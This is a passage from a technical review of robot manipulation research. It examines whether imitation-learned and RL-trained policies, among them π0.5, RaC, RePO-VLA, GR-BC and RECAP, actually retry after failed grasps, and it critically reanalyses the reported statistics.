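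The labels also overlap. Yu and Qiu write that each failed trial gets a single label for its main cause, but their table contains 489 labels for 181 failed trials, or 2.7 per trial. All 39 of Wall-X's failures are labeled as both unstable grasps and loops. The counts are therefore better read as a list of what happened in the trials than as a breakdown of causes. The overlap probably explains much of the difference between the 91–100% for unstable grasps on the SO-101 and the 32% for approach and grasp errors from Zhang and colleagues, who counted only the earliest error in each trial. They also noticed that ACT made unstable attempts to grasp again when objects were in new places, but didn't count them.

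The four policies differed more in how often they showed a "state mismatch", which means that the policy continues as if a failed step had succeeded, for example by carrying an empty gripper to the box. This happened in 98% of ACT's failed trials, 70% of SmolVLA's, 62% of Wall-X's and 46% of π0.5's. Nearly all of the failed trials also contained loops, so in many of them the robot must have both repeated movements and moved on with an empty gripper.

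The recovery rates are uncertain because they rest on few events. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. This probability is about 0.008 for π0.5 against SmolVLA, 0.03 for π0.5 against ACT and 0.4 for π0.5 against Wall-X. The data suggest that π0.5 recovers more often than the two weakest policies, but they don't show a clear difference between π0.5 and Wall-X. The probabilities may be too low, because the test treats every opportunity as independent, while several can come from the same trial.

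The mix of tasks also affects the comparison. Packing produced 11 of the 19 recoveries, all by π0.5 and Wall-X. Colour sorting produced only one recovery from 39 opportunities, 16 of which were Wall-X's. Without colour sorting, π0.5 recovered in 8 of 18 cases (44%) and Wall-X in 8 of 23 (35%). When inserting the pen, ACT recovered in 2 of 4 cases and π0.5 in 1 of 5, but these are too few cases to conclude much about either policy.

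It is also unclear what counts as an opportunity. Yu and Qiu define it as any failure event, so every failed trial should include at least one unrecovered opportunity. Yet ACT has 53 failed trials and only 29 unrecovered opportunities, and the other three policies show similar shortfalls. Counting one unrecovered opportunity per failed trial would make the rates 19% for π0.5, 17% for Wall-X, 4% for ACT and 2% for SmolVLA. The gap between the two best policies would almost disappear, but both would remain well ahead of the other two.

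Even a reliable difference wouldn't explain why some policies recover more often. Yu and Qiu attribute the differences largely to architecture and learning method, because all four policies trained on the same demonstrations. But the VLA policies, unlike ACT, had already been pretrained. π0.5's pretraining data may include second reaches, or just a wider variety of grasps. Pretraining evidently isn't enough, since SmolVLA recovered only once. Training one architecture with and without the same pretraining would be a cleaner test. Yu and Qiu have published their 400 demonstrations, so other researchers can at least check how many contain a second grasp.

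### Starting from recorded failures

Liu and colleagues start every rollout from a failure, which avoids the question of what counts as an opportunity. To collect the failures, they ran policies on the simulated LIBERO tasks and saved the scenes where the robots went wrong. A vision-language model located and classified the failures, and human reviewers checked its labels. The resulting benchmark has 2,178 scenes.

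The scenes fall into four levels. At the first, the object has hardly moved and the robot only needs to repeat the failed action. At the second, it has to adjust the action to a small change. At the third, it must first restore the object, such as a displaced bowl. At the fourth, it must clear away something else that blocks the task.

Liu and colleagues tested six policies trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. Four were VLA policies, and two used networks that model how a scene changes over time. Average success across the policies and the four task groups was 33% at the first level, 22% at the second, 14% at the third and 3% at the fourth. One of the policies, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 95–98% of the tasks in each group from normal starting positions, but 16–33% from the failure scenes. The results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are identical in seven of 16 places, including all four levels of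 the largest group, which may be a copying error.

The 33% is the closest figure here to a success rate for plain retries. Liu and colleagues scored only whether the robot eventually completed the task, and each rollout lasted up to 26 seconds, long enough for several reaches, so the figure isn't the chance that a single second reach works. The scenes are also a hard sample, because a policy had already failed in each one.

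Other results from the benchmark suggest how hard recovering from a failure is. When the policies continued from a state before the failure, they succeeded in 15–38% of cases, depending on the group of tasks. This is far below their usual rates, even though nothing had gone wrong yet, and fits the idea that repeated attempts in the same scene tend to fail for the same reason. When they continued from a state after the failure was complete, they succeeded in only 0.3–6.7% of cases. In one example, a policy continued from states saved every 20 steps during a failed attempt to stack bowls. It succeeded from the two states before the failure and from none of the later ones.

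The benchmark could also test the stuck-gripper explanation from the BEHAVIOR Challenge. Liu and colleagues started half of the rollouts with the gripper open and half with it closed, keeping the arm in the same position. If copying policies fail mainly because they don't reopen the gripper, success should be much lower in the closed condition. The main results combine the two conditions, so they don't show whether it is. In one recorded case with a different problem, a robot missed a bowl and moved its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate.

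None of these benchmarks reports how many attempts each success took. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a robot hand to grasp, reports a simple measure that would help, the share of successes that came after the first attempt. The policy has 20 seconds and continues after a failed grasp without a reset. For two versions of the policy on an arm, this share was 14.1% and 19.4%, compared with at most 0.8% for the other grasping methods tested.

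The SO-101 data allow a rough version of this calculation. The table's recovery column is headed "Recovered Successes", which may mean that it includes only recoveries in trials that ended in success. If so, recoveries contributed to at most 8 of π0.5's 45 successes (18%), 8 of Wall-X's 41 (20%), 2 of ACT's 27 (7%) and 1 of SmolVLA's 26 (4%). These shares depend on both how often the first attempt fails and how well the policy retries, so a share near zero could mean either that the policy almost never misses or that it almost never recovers when it does.

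## Training experiments with failed and corrected attempts

Policies trained on clean demonstrations rarely recover from a failed step, so several teams have added examples of recovery to the training data. Typically, they run the policy until something goes wrong, have a person or a program supply a correction, and retrain the policy with that correction included. Success rates usually rise after retraining.

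A robot's success rate can rise because it retries after failures or because it misses less often, so a higher rate alone does not show that it has learned to retry. Let f be the share of runs in which the first attempt works, and r the share of the other runs that succeed on a retry. Total success is then f + (1 − f)r. In one experiment below, average success was 64% with one training method and 91% with another. A robot trained with the second method might still miss on the first attempt in 36% of runs and succeed on a retry in three-quarters of those (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.91), or it might get 91% of first attempts right and never retry. Distinguishing these cases requires counts of failures and retries, or a test that starts after a failure. New recordings also make the dataset larger, so a fair baseline needs the same number of recordings.

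### How operators record corrections

Ross and colleagues' DAgger needs expert labels, which a computer program can supply easily, but a person would have to specify the right joint commands while the policy moves the arm. HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead lets a person watch the robot and take over when it starts to fail. The policy then trains again with the person's actions added to its data, and the cycle repeats.

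The operator has to take over quickly and smoothly. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used virtual-reality controllers. While the operator holds a side button, the arm follows the hand, and when the operator lets go, the policy resumes. The arm copies only the hand's movement since the button press, so the operator doesn't have to match the robot's pose first. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a SpaceMouse, a knob that a person pushes and twists to steer the arm. Any input takes control from the policy, which resumes after a short pause.

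Operators can also stage failures, though Hu and colleagues object that these may not resemble the ones a policy makes. For *RePO-VLA*, by Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), operators deliberately drove a real robot into bad states, for example with an object half slipped from the gripper, and then recorded the way back. This produces more severe failures per hour than waiting for the policy to fail. In simulation, the team used a program to inject errors and also used rollouts in which a trained policy went wrong by itself.

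### Clean data and mixed data

Black and colleagues at Physical Intelligence made an influential argument for imperfect data in their 2024 paper on π0. A policy trained only on high-quality demonstrations doesn't learn to recover from mistakes, they said, because such data rarely contain any, and one trained only on lower-quality data doesn't learn to work efficiently. They therefore pretrained on a large, varied dataset and fine-tuned on clean demonstrations. Their intuition was that the policy would act as in the clean data when it could, and fall back on recoveries from pretraining when it made a mistake.

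Later work supports the first part of the argument more than it supports the hope that mixed data will supply enough recoveries. Hu and colleagues examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of recordings of teleoperated robots. Only 3.68% of the episodes contained a recovery, defined as a return to an earlier, familiar state, and 16.58% contained a correction that moved the task forward. Pretraining on such data gives a policy few second attempts to copy.

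Mixed data can also make a policy worse. Liufu and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on complete recordings of failures and repairs, and it did worse than one trained only on successes. The effect depends on which parts of a recording the policy copies.

### Which part of a recording to copy

A recording might show the gripper closing beside the cup before an operator takes over, reopens it and grasps the cup. Training on the whole recording helps a policy recover after a miss, but also makes it more likely to miss, because it copies the failed grasp too. Adding 50 such recordings to 200 clean demonstrations means that one in five examples of the approach ends in a miss, and adding 200 raises that to one in two.

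Liufu and colleagues describe the problem as causal confusion, in which the policy learns to treat the mistake as the trigger for the repair. But their policy has no memory, so the simpler explanation is that it copies the mistaken movements.

One solution is to keep only the repair. In its first training stage, RePO-VLA cuts the recording where the repair begins and stores what follows as a separate episode. That episode starts with an empty closed gripper and includes the movements that fix the problem, but not the ones that caused it.

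The second stage returns the mistakes to the training data with labels. Successful movements and repairs are labeled 1, and mistakes that precede a repair are labeled 0. Runs that never recover are labeled V(1 − t/T)³, where V measures how closely the run resembles successful ones, t is the time elapsed and T is the length of the run. The label falls to an eighth of V by the halfway point, but a good approach that ends in a bad grasp still gets some credit. The policy receives the label as an extra input during training, and this input is always 1 when the policy controls the robot. π0.7's prompts for top quality and no mistakes work in a similar way.

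Liufu and colleagues compared several of these choices on a towel-folding task with two real robot arms. In the disturbed runs, a person interfered once, for example by moving the towel.

| Training | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
| Whole recovery episodes added, everything copied equally | 0% | not tested |
| Only the repairs added | 40% | 20% |
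| Mixed data with four times the recoveries, everything copied equally | 20% | 20% |
| Same mixed data, weighted by a separate progress model | 50% | 20% |
| Same mixed data, with RePO-VLA's value labels | 70% | 70% |

Each percentage comes from ten runs, so the difference between 0% and 40% is four runs. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09 for that difference, and about 0.07 for the difference in disturbed runs between the last row and equal copying of the same data. These results are individually weak, but they are all in the direction the copying argument predicts. Keeping only the repairs isn't always enough, since it made no difference to towel folding.

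Another test changed only the label that the trained policy received at run time. The policy folded the towel in 22 of 30 runs when the label was 1 and in 14 of 30 when it was 0. The label apparently affects what the robot does, although the policy still succeeded almost half the time when prompted for the worst behaviour.

### Starting from a known failure

RePO-VLA's main result is a rise in success under disturbance from 20% (4 of 20 runs) to 75% (15 of 20), a difference that chance would rarely produce (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.001). The baseline is π0.5 fine-tuned on 200 successful demonstrations per task. Each policy attempted water pouring and towel folding ten times each. The operator didn't know which policy was running, and a fixed schedule determined the type and stage of each disturbance.

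The 75% result required about 200 recovery episodes per task, four times the original number. Liufu and colleagues tested four tasks with the original 50 episodes per task. The baseline succeeded in 20% of disturbed runs, the policy from the first stage in 37.5%, and the policy from both stages in 30%. The team explains that 50 episodes contain too few examples for the value labels to be useful.

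Part of the gain comes from better performance in general, since success without the disturbance rose from 35% to 80% on the same two tasks. But the disturbance also lowered success less, with a relative drop of 6% for RePO-VLA (from 80% to 75%) compared with 43% for the baseline (from 35% to 20%). These ratios are rough because each success rate comes from 20 runs, but they suggest that the policy got better at repairing failures as well as at avoiding them.

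More data alone is unlikely to explain the towel-folding result, because training on the same recordings without value labels left success under disturbance at 20%. The team reported no such control for water pouring. They also didn't try adding 200 more clean demonstrations, which would show whether recoveries help more than ordinary data.

The simulated test isolates recovery better. When the policy begins to grasp, the simulator holds the gripper open for about a second, and the evaluation covers what happens next, so a policy can't do well just by approaching objects more accurately. Across ten two-armed tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 15.0% of disturbed runs in tidy scenes and 15.4% in randomised ones, while RePO-VLA succeeded in 37.0% and 43.0%.

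Two of the ten tasks, opening a laptop and pressing a stapler, hardly test recovery, because π0.5 did about as well on them with the disturbance as without it. On the other eight, success rose from 3.5% to 25% in tidy scenes and from 4% to 32.5% in randomised ones. The protocol specifies 50 rollouts per task, but all 20 of RePO-VLA's results are multiples of 10%, which suggests only ten were run. Even so, the gap on the eight tasks is large.

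The training data already covered this type of failure, since the errors in it included a forced 30-frame opening of the gripper during a lift, much like the 30-frame opening in the test. Liufu and colleagues therefore limit their claim to kinds of failure that the data cover. They also scored only whether the task succeeded, not how many attempts it took. Some successes may not involve a second reach, since a gripper that is still around the object when the forced opening ends only has to close.

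### Backing up before trying again

Operators in HG-DAgger usually continue the task from wherever the robot got stuck. In RaC, by Hu and colleagues, operators first return the robot to a state that is common in the original demonstrations, then complete the step. In the shirt-hanging task, for example, the operator pulls the hanger back out of the collar before inserting it again. To show operators where to return the robot, the software overlays the camera image with a heat map of the gripper's usual positions.

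The episode ends as soon as the operator has corrected the failed step. If it continued, later steps would start from situations that the policy and the operator had produced together, which the policy might not reach alone. Training uses the operator's movements, and uses the policy's own only from episodes in which it completed the whole task without help.

The reasoning is that retreating is easier to learn than inserting a hanger, because many positions above the shirt are good enough to restart from, but only a narrow range of movements gets the hanger into the collar. A policy that can retreat reliably can make several attempts, and Hu and colleagues argue that the chance of them all failing falls exponentially with the number of attempts. This holds only if the attempts are independent, and retreating to a familiar state doesn't guarantee that.

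The policy takes no language instruction, so it isn't a VLA model. It has about 370 million parameters and learns one task at a time. The team trained it to hang a shirt, seal an airtight container and pack a takeaway box, all with two real arms, and to do an assembly task in simulation. Each real-robot evaluation had 60 trials.

After training on five hours of data, the robot hung up the shirt in 78.3% of trials, with a 95% interval of 66–87%. Hu and colleagues compare this with two earlier systems from other laboratories. ALOHA Unleashed reached 75% with 5,345 demonstrations, or about 89 hours if each took a minute, and the VLA model GR-3 reached roughly 64% with 116 hours. The team bases its reported tenfold saving in data on these figures. But the robots differed, and Hu and colleagues estimated GR-3's success rate from a bar chart.

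The comparison within their own laboratory is more reliable and shows a smaller saving. On shirt hanging, RaC needed at most half as much data as clean demonstrations for the same performance. It also outperformed HG-DAgger with the same budget for human recordings. RaC also trained on runs its policy completed alone, which didn't count towards the budget, and this gave it an advantage over the clean-demonstration policy. HG-DAgger kept such runs too, so its comparison with RaC is a better measure of the value of retreating.

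In the simulated task, RaC's recordings contained one to two frames of pushing forward for every frame of retreat. Recordings made without the retreat rule contained three to ten, and retreats became rarer in later rounds. Ending the episode after the repair helped even without the retreat rule.

RaC is the only one of these experiments that reports how often the robot recovered. Hu and colleagues compared each policy's success rate with its average number of recoveries per fully successful rollout. Policies from later training rounds recovered and succeeded more often, and the success rate rose nearly linearly with the number of recoveries. Hu and colleagues compare this to language models that solve more problems when they reason for longer.

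The correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retrying. Each point represents a different policy, and the later policies had trained on more data of every kind. The count also leaves out failed rollouts, in which a robot may have retreated and tried again many times. A more direct test would limit a single policy to no retries, then one, then two, and so on.

Rollout lengths provide some further evidence of retrying. In simulation, RaC's successful rollouts took longer than those of policies trained on clean demonstrations or with HG-DAgger. Retrying would lengthen successful rollouts, whereas better first attempts alone should have shortened them or left their length unchanged. In one odd rollout of a policy trained on clean demonstrations, the arms kept pressing with excessive force until the part went in. This counted as a success, although the robot never backed away.

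### Weighting one second at a time

To cut out repairs, someone has to mark where they begin. Li and colleagues avoid this by estimating whether each recorded second of movement brought the task closer to completion. Their method, GR-BC, works on all the recordings together, including demonstrations, the policy's own runs and human takeovers.

The method first takes a snapshot from each recording every half-second and links consecutive snapshots. It then links snapshots from different recordings if they look alike in all three camera views and the gripper is open in both or closed in both. A standard shortest-path search, working backwards from every successful ending, finds R, the fewest frames between each snapshot and success along these links. Progress is p = 1 − R/R_max, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, where R_max is near the largest R in the data.

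If a one-second chunk changes progress by Δ, its weight in training is

w = 1 + 0.5 tanh(20Δ)

as long as Δ is above 0.002 and progress never drops by more than 0.03 along the way. Otherwise the weight is zero. A chunk that covers 5% of the task gets a weight of 1.38. Since every chunk that passes gets between 1.02 and 1.5, the main effect is to remove the chunks that don't.

When the gripper closes beside the cup, R jumps because the robot now has to reopen it before doing anything useful. The chunk containing the miss therefore gets no weight. Reopening the gripper reduces R, so the policy copies that action, even though the arm may be moving away from the cup. The gripper states must match because otherwise the search could jump from a gripper closed on air to an open one in another recording, and the reopening would seem unnecessary.

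The method can use most of the failed runs. In the data for one task, the links between recordings connected 98.3% of the snapshots from failed runs to a successful ending. About a quarter of all chunks got zero weight, and movements just before a human takeover got an average of 0.42 times the weight of normal ones.

Li and colleagues tested GR-BC on four precise tasks with one real arm. The robot had to insert a four-hole part into a socket, mount a graphics card, tighten two small screws and push a memory stick into a slot about 1 mm wide. They started with 100–215 demonstrations per task and added 80–120 rollouts in each round. Their main baseline, which they call "DAgger-style", started from the same policy and learned to imitate all the recordings with equal weight, including the policy's own mistakes.

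After the last round, GR-BC succeeded in 91% of runs on average. *浙大推出 GR‑BC 算法，挖掘失败试错数据提升机器人精细操作能力* (杨, 2026), a report from the Chinese news outlet DoNews, gives 64% for the equal-weight baseline and 98%, 93%, 89% and 83% for GR-BC on the four tasks. Li and colleagues' table gives 92% for the graphics card task, the second of the four.

That table also shows each training round, for three VLA models on the graphics-card task.

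| Model | Round 1, equal weights → GR-BC | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 8% → 14% | 17% → 67% | 63% → 92% |
| π0.5 | 12% → 14% | 18% → 69% | 55% → 93% |
| SmolVLA | 8% → 10% | 8% → 12% | 14% → 35% |

Both methods used the same data, so the gap can't come from extra recordings. With X-VLA, equal weighting needed three rounds to get about as far as GR-BC got in two. One round on this task is about 120 rollouts, so GR-BC's weighting saved roughly that much robot time. The experiment stopped after three rounds, so it is unclear whether equal weighting would eventually catch up.

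Li and colleagues didn't count retries, so the whole improvement could have come from fewer first failures. The baseline's training data include the policy's own misalignments, and GR-BC removes many of them. A policy that no longer copies bad insertions should make fewer of them, even if it gets no better at repairing them. The researchers could separate the two effects by starting both policies from the same misaligned card.

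A similar method helps even when the recordings contain no failed policy runs or operator corrections. *TOPReward* (2026) used progress scores to weight 50 demonstrations for each of six real tasks, and partial success was higher on all six than with equal weights. The demonstrations may still have included hesitations and detours. Some of GR-BC's gain may likewise come from removing wasted movement.

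### Repairs without an operator

Human corrections are slow to collect, and three other projects generate the training signal automatically. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) does so in simulation. A motion planner solves a task in stages, and the software shifts or rotates the arm's target in one stage, or makes the arm stand still. If the task then fails, the software takes the difference between a pose on the faulty path and one on the correct path as a candidate repair. It replays the task with the faulty pose followed by the correct one and keeps the repair only if the task succeeds. This produced 131,000 pairs of failures and repairs for three tasks with cubes, and the team added about 56,000 examples without failures.

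Lin and colleagues used these repairs to train a separate vision-language model, not the robot's policy. This model takes control every ten steps. If it detects a developing failure, it outputs a small correction to the gripper's pose, and then the policy continues. On new simulated cases, the model distinguished failures from normal progress 91% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-4o.

With this helper, average success on the three tasks rose from 14.7% to 37.3% for OpenVLA, from 90.7% to 98.7% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 78.7% to 82.7% for π0-FAST. All the task results are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 runs per task. If so, the π0-FAST gain is three more successes in 75 runs, which could easily be chance. The larger OpenVLA gain is unlikely to be chance. OpenVLA-OFT also improved from 53.3% to 70.7% on tasks with objects new to the helper.

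Most of this is probably preventing failures rather than retrying after them. The software looks for repairs that work before a failure is complete, and Lin and colleagues describe the corrections as nudges when the arm is stuck or about to fail. In their example, OpenVLA's arm barely moves at the start until a few nudges get it going. Preventing a miss is useful, but it raises f in the formula above, not r. Lin and colleagues compared each policy only with and without the helper. Random nudges might also free a stuck arm, so comparing the helper with random nudges would show how much its training contributes.

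*Failing Forward* uses failures as examples of what to avoid. It adds a second action generator to π0.5 and trains it only on failed runs. While the main generator turns noise into actions, the method subtracts a multiple of the failure generator's prediction. The multiple is proportional to 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two generators' predictions. Early in a reach, successful and failed runs look alike, so the angle is small and the policy acts almost normally. The correction grows as the predictions diverge.

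The method can run with or without repaired recordings, so the experiments separate its contribution from that of the recordings. Each simulation result below comes from 150 rollouts.

| Training and guidance | Lifting a peg upright | Placing a bowl and a spoon |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 71.3% | 38.6% |
| Repaired failures added | 76.7% | 45.3% |
| Steering away from failures | 81.3% | 50.7% |
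| Both | 90.7% | 56.7% |

Steering helped more than the repairs on these two tasks, and their effects were roughly additive. On a real arm that had to pick up a cube, the researchers tested the same trained network with steering off and on. Steering raised success from 25 of 50 trials to 46 of 50.

These experiments don't count retries either, and the method should prevent bad first grasps. The results for individual cube positions fit this. In one position, the robot succeeded in none of ten trials without steering and in eight with it. A policy that misses every time from the same position needs a different grasp, and steering could provide one on the first attempt as well as on the second.

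The third method, DGAC, constructs repairs for real failures without an operator. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train three networks on videos of people handling objects, then adapt them to robots. One proposes actions, one predicts the resulting scene, and one estimates how close that scene is to success. The software matches a moment in a failed run to a moment in a successful run with similar progress and a similar image. It generates several actions that blend what the policy would do at each moment, predicts their outcomes and keeps the most promising action. That action replaces the failed one in the training data. If no successful moment is similar enough, the software makes no repair.

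On seven real tasks with two kinds of robot, DGAC raised average success from 40% for plain imitation to 81%. The improved policy also learned from its own runs, so a comparison with another method that used those runs is more informative. On five of the tasks, Chen and colleagues used the same networks and runs but generated training data by predicting how the current policy would continue and keeping the better continuations. That method reached 70.7%, compared with 85.3% for DGAC. A policy's own continuations may repeat its mistakes, which could explain why actions taken from successful runs work better.

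Chen and colleagues also had the robot carry out some of the generated repairs from failed states, and report that it recovered. This is direct evidence that the repairs can work, but it doesn't show how often the retrained policy needs them, since the success rates combine first attempts and retries. The gain isn't limited to policies trained on human videos. On the project website for *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that π0.5 improved from 62.7% to 88.0% with DGAC. It reached 68.0% with RECAP, a reinforcement-learning method that can also use human corrections but had none here.

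## Reinforcement-learning experiments

A policy trained only by imitation may retry a failed grasp because its demonstrations include retries, or by chance. With reinforcement learning (RL), if the robot happens to reopen an empty gripper and then picks up a cup, training can make that sequence more likely even if no operator ever performed it. But RL can also improve the first grasp until the robot seldom needs a second.

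### Regrasping before VLA policies

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) reported regrasping in robots that had learned by trial and error, five years before the first VLA policy. Seven robot arms made 580,000 attempts to grasp objects in bins over about 800 robot-hours. The network had only 1.2 million parameters and took no instructions. Its inputs were an image from an over-the-shoulder camera, the gripper's height, and whether the gripper was open or closed.

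The network learned Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, V(s′) is the value of the best action there, and the factor γ makes later rewards count less. If the gripper has closed on nothing, reopening it leads to a situation much like the start of a successful grasp, where V is high, so reopening gets a high value too. The reopening and the successful grasp can come from different episodes, so the data don't have to contain a complete retry.

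The training data must include examples of the gripper reopening. The programs that collected the first data did not choose when to reopen it. The learned policy later collected data too, taking a random action at 20% of steps, and 17% of those random actions opened or closed the gripper. The gripper therefore switched at random at least once in about half of the episodes that lasted the full 20 steps.

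A simulated test suggests that such unplanned actions matter a great deal. A policy succeeded 20% of the time after training on 300,000 steps from a scripted program that always moved down, closed the gripper and moved up. The success rate was 37% with the same number of steps from a half-trained policy, and 86% with an equal mixture of the two.

The reward for an attempt was 1 if the robot held an object at the end and 0 otherwise, and every step before the end reduced it by 0.05. The policy could also end the attempt itself. If we ignore the discount γ, a second grasp that takes five more steps reduces the reward by 0.25, so it is worth making only if it has more than a 25% chance of success. When the chance is lower, stopping gives a higher expected reward. In tests on the real robots, a policy trained only on stored data succeeded 87% of the time with a learned stopping decision and 81%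 with a scripted one. After further practice, the rates were 96% and 95%.

The 96% success rate comes from 714 attempts on new objects, after 28,000 additional practice grasps. An earlier grasping method reached 78%. The gripper could close several times in each attempt, so these figures include any regrasps. Kalashnikov and colleagues show examples of regrasps, such as the robot gripping an object more securely after it slips out during the lift, but they don't count them.

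In their closest approach to a controlled test, a person pushed a tennis ball away the first time it was between the gripper's fingers. The robot still picked it up in 28 of 38 trials, compared with 4 of 25 for the earlier method. The earlier method couldn't control when the gripper opened or closed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. If the fingers had not yet closed when the ball moved, the robot was adjusting its first grasp rather than retrying after a failed one.

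The robots also got into something like repetition loops. In dense clutter, the policy sometimes regrasped repeatedly, though this often worked in the end. While emptying a bin, it failed several times in a row to grasp a small lock stuck in a corner.

### How a reward can add a retry or remove the need for one

RL raises or lowers the probability of an action according to its advantage, which is how much better or worse its outcome is than the policy's average outcome in the same situation.

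Suppose that after a missed grasp, a policy carries on with an empty gripper 90% of the time and always fails. In the other 10% it reopens the gripper, and half of those attempts succeed. The average success rate after a miss is then 5%, so the advantage is 0.45 for reopening and −0.05 for carrying on. Training therefore favours reopening, even if no one ever demonstrated it. But if the policy never reopens the gripper, there is no successful retry to reward.

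The same calculation applies to earlier actions. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a post announcing an RL-trained policy, gives the example of a robot that can't insert a portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) into an espresso machine because it picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle earlier. If training can trace the failure back to the grasp, the policy learns to pick up the portafilter correctly and doesn't need to retry the insertion.

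In the formula f + (1 − f)r from the correction experiments, RL can raise f, the share of first attempts that succeed, or r, the share of the remaining runs that succeed on a retry. These improvements can interfere with each other, because as first attempts improve, the robot has fewer failures to practise on and its retries may stop improving.

### How RECAP learns from good and bad actions

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), the method behind the espresso-making policy. RECAP trains a whole VLA policy on demonstrations, the policy's own runs and human corrections.

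Each round begins with the robot attempting the task. People label every run a success or a failure, and in some runs an operator takes over to correct a mistake. All the labeled runs, including those with corrections, go into one dataset with the earlier recordings.

A separate network, the value function, then learns to use the camera images and the instruction to predict how many steps remain until success. It trains on the number of steps that actually remained in the recorded runs, with failed runs given a very low value. The network outputs probabilities for 201 possible values, and the prediction V is the average of those values weighted by their probabilities.

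The next step estimates whether each recorded second of movement was better or worse than usual. The formula is

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊₄₉) + V(oₜ₊₅₀) − V(oₜ)

where r is the reward at each step and o is the observation. The arms take 50 commands a second, and each step costs 1. If the value function predicts 400 remaining steps before a grasp and 550 after a miss, then A = −50 − 550 + 400 = −200. If reopening the gripper and lowering the arm reduces the prediction from 550 to 480 within the next second, that movement gets −50 − 480 + 550 = +20. The retry starts from a bad position, but the formula compares it with what usually happens from that position, so it can still score well.

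RECAP converts this number into a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", by comparing it with a threshold for the task. Usually about 40% of the data from the policy's own runs are above the threshold. The policy trains by imitation on all the data, including the misses, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works on its own, the label is always set to positive. Liufu and colleagues' value labels and the quality scores in π0.7's prompts rely on the same principle.

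By Bayes' rule, conditioning a policy on a positive label makes it more likely to choose actions that received that label more often than average. Suppose the recordings contain 100 moments just after a miss. The arm reopened its gripper in 10 of them and carried on in the other 90. If 8 of the reopenings and 18 of the other moments have a positive label, then 8 of the 26 positive examples are reopenings. A policy that has learned these proportions reopens its gripper 31% of the time when the label is positive, up from 10% without the label.

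The effect can be sharpened at run time by raising the ratio between the two probabilities to a power β, according to the rule

π̂(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) × (π(a | positive, o) / π(a | o))^β

With β = 1, the result is the policy with a positive label. With β = 2, the share of reopenings in the example rises to 64%. Amin and colleagues sometimes use values between 1.5 and 2.5, but warn that high values can make the movements too aggressive. Neither the label nor β helps if the recordings contain no reopenings. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP explores in a simple way, relying on randomness in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions.

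Human corrections always get a positive label, whatever the value function predicts. This ensures that the policy copies the repairs, on the assumption that the operator's actions are good, but it also labels slow or clumsy repairs as good. If a policy trained on corrections retries more often, the reward may have contributed little, because the policy may just be copying the operators.

After each round, both networks restart from their pretrained versions and train on all the data for the task. Amin and colleagues found that this prevented the policy from drifting over several rounds.

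### What this reward implies for trying again

RECAP gives a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful run, and a large penalty, −C, at the end of a failed one. A run that succeeds after 1,000 more steps therefore has a remaining total reward of about −1,000, while a run that reaches the time limit gets −1 for every remaining step and then −C.

This policy, unlike the one in *QT-Opt*, has no command for ending the attempt. Waiting for the time limit is the worst outcome, so the reward favors another try, however small its chance of success. If every action from some position leads to failure, they all have about the same advantage, so the labels contain no useful information about what to do instead. The reward also has no term for force or wear, although the robot is penalized for damage when people count the run as a failure, as they do if it drops the portafilter or spills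 the coffee.

The penalty per step also favours preventing misses, but only when the extra care takes fewer steps than the retries it avoids. Suppose a quick reach takes 150 steps and each miss adds another 200. If the quick reach works 60% of the time and attempts are independent, the robot needs an average of 283 steps to get the cup. A more careful reach that takes 180 steps and works 95% of the time needs an average of only 191, so it earns a higher reward. But if the quick reach works 90% of the time, it needs an average of only 172 steps and earns more than the careful reach, even though it misses twice as often.

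### Results without a count of retries

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot. Their main measure was throughput, the number of tasks completed successfully per hour. Except where noted, the table shows changes relative to a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations of the same task.

| Task | Time limit | Robot's own runs and corrected runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 and none, in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% after the first round |
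| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 and 287 | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 and 429 | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Assembling and labelling boxes | 600 s | 600 and 360, in each of two rounds | Throughput fell in the first round and doubled in the second; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

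Final success was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. If failures on the espresso task were halved and final success was a little over 90%, the earlier policy must have succeeded about 80% of the time. Going from 80% to 90% raises throughput by only an eighth, so most of the doubling came from faster runs, with the average attempt taking roughly 44% less time. Physical Intelligence reports in its post that espresso success itself more than doubled. That would mean failures fell to less than a fifth of their earlier rate, which doesn't fit the paper's figure.

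Faster runs suggest that the policy didn't improve mainly by retrying more often, since every retry takes time. It may have made fewer mistakes, repaired them faster, or just moved faster. Amin and colleagues didn't count retries, so their results can't separate these explanations. Most failures in box assembly were time-outs, which could mean that the robot was working too slowly, had stalled, or was repeating a failed step.

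In one successful laundry run, the robot's left arm swung up and crumpled a shirt the robot had already folded, and the robot folded it again. The value function's prediction dropped at the mistake. Physical Intelligence also describes the robot picking up several flattened boxes that had stuck together and putting the extra ones back, and refolding a box after a mistake. These cases show that the policy can repair errors, but not that it does so more often after RL.

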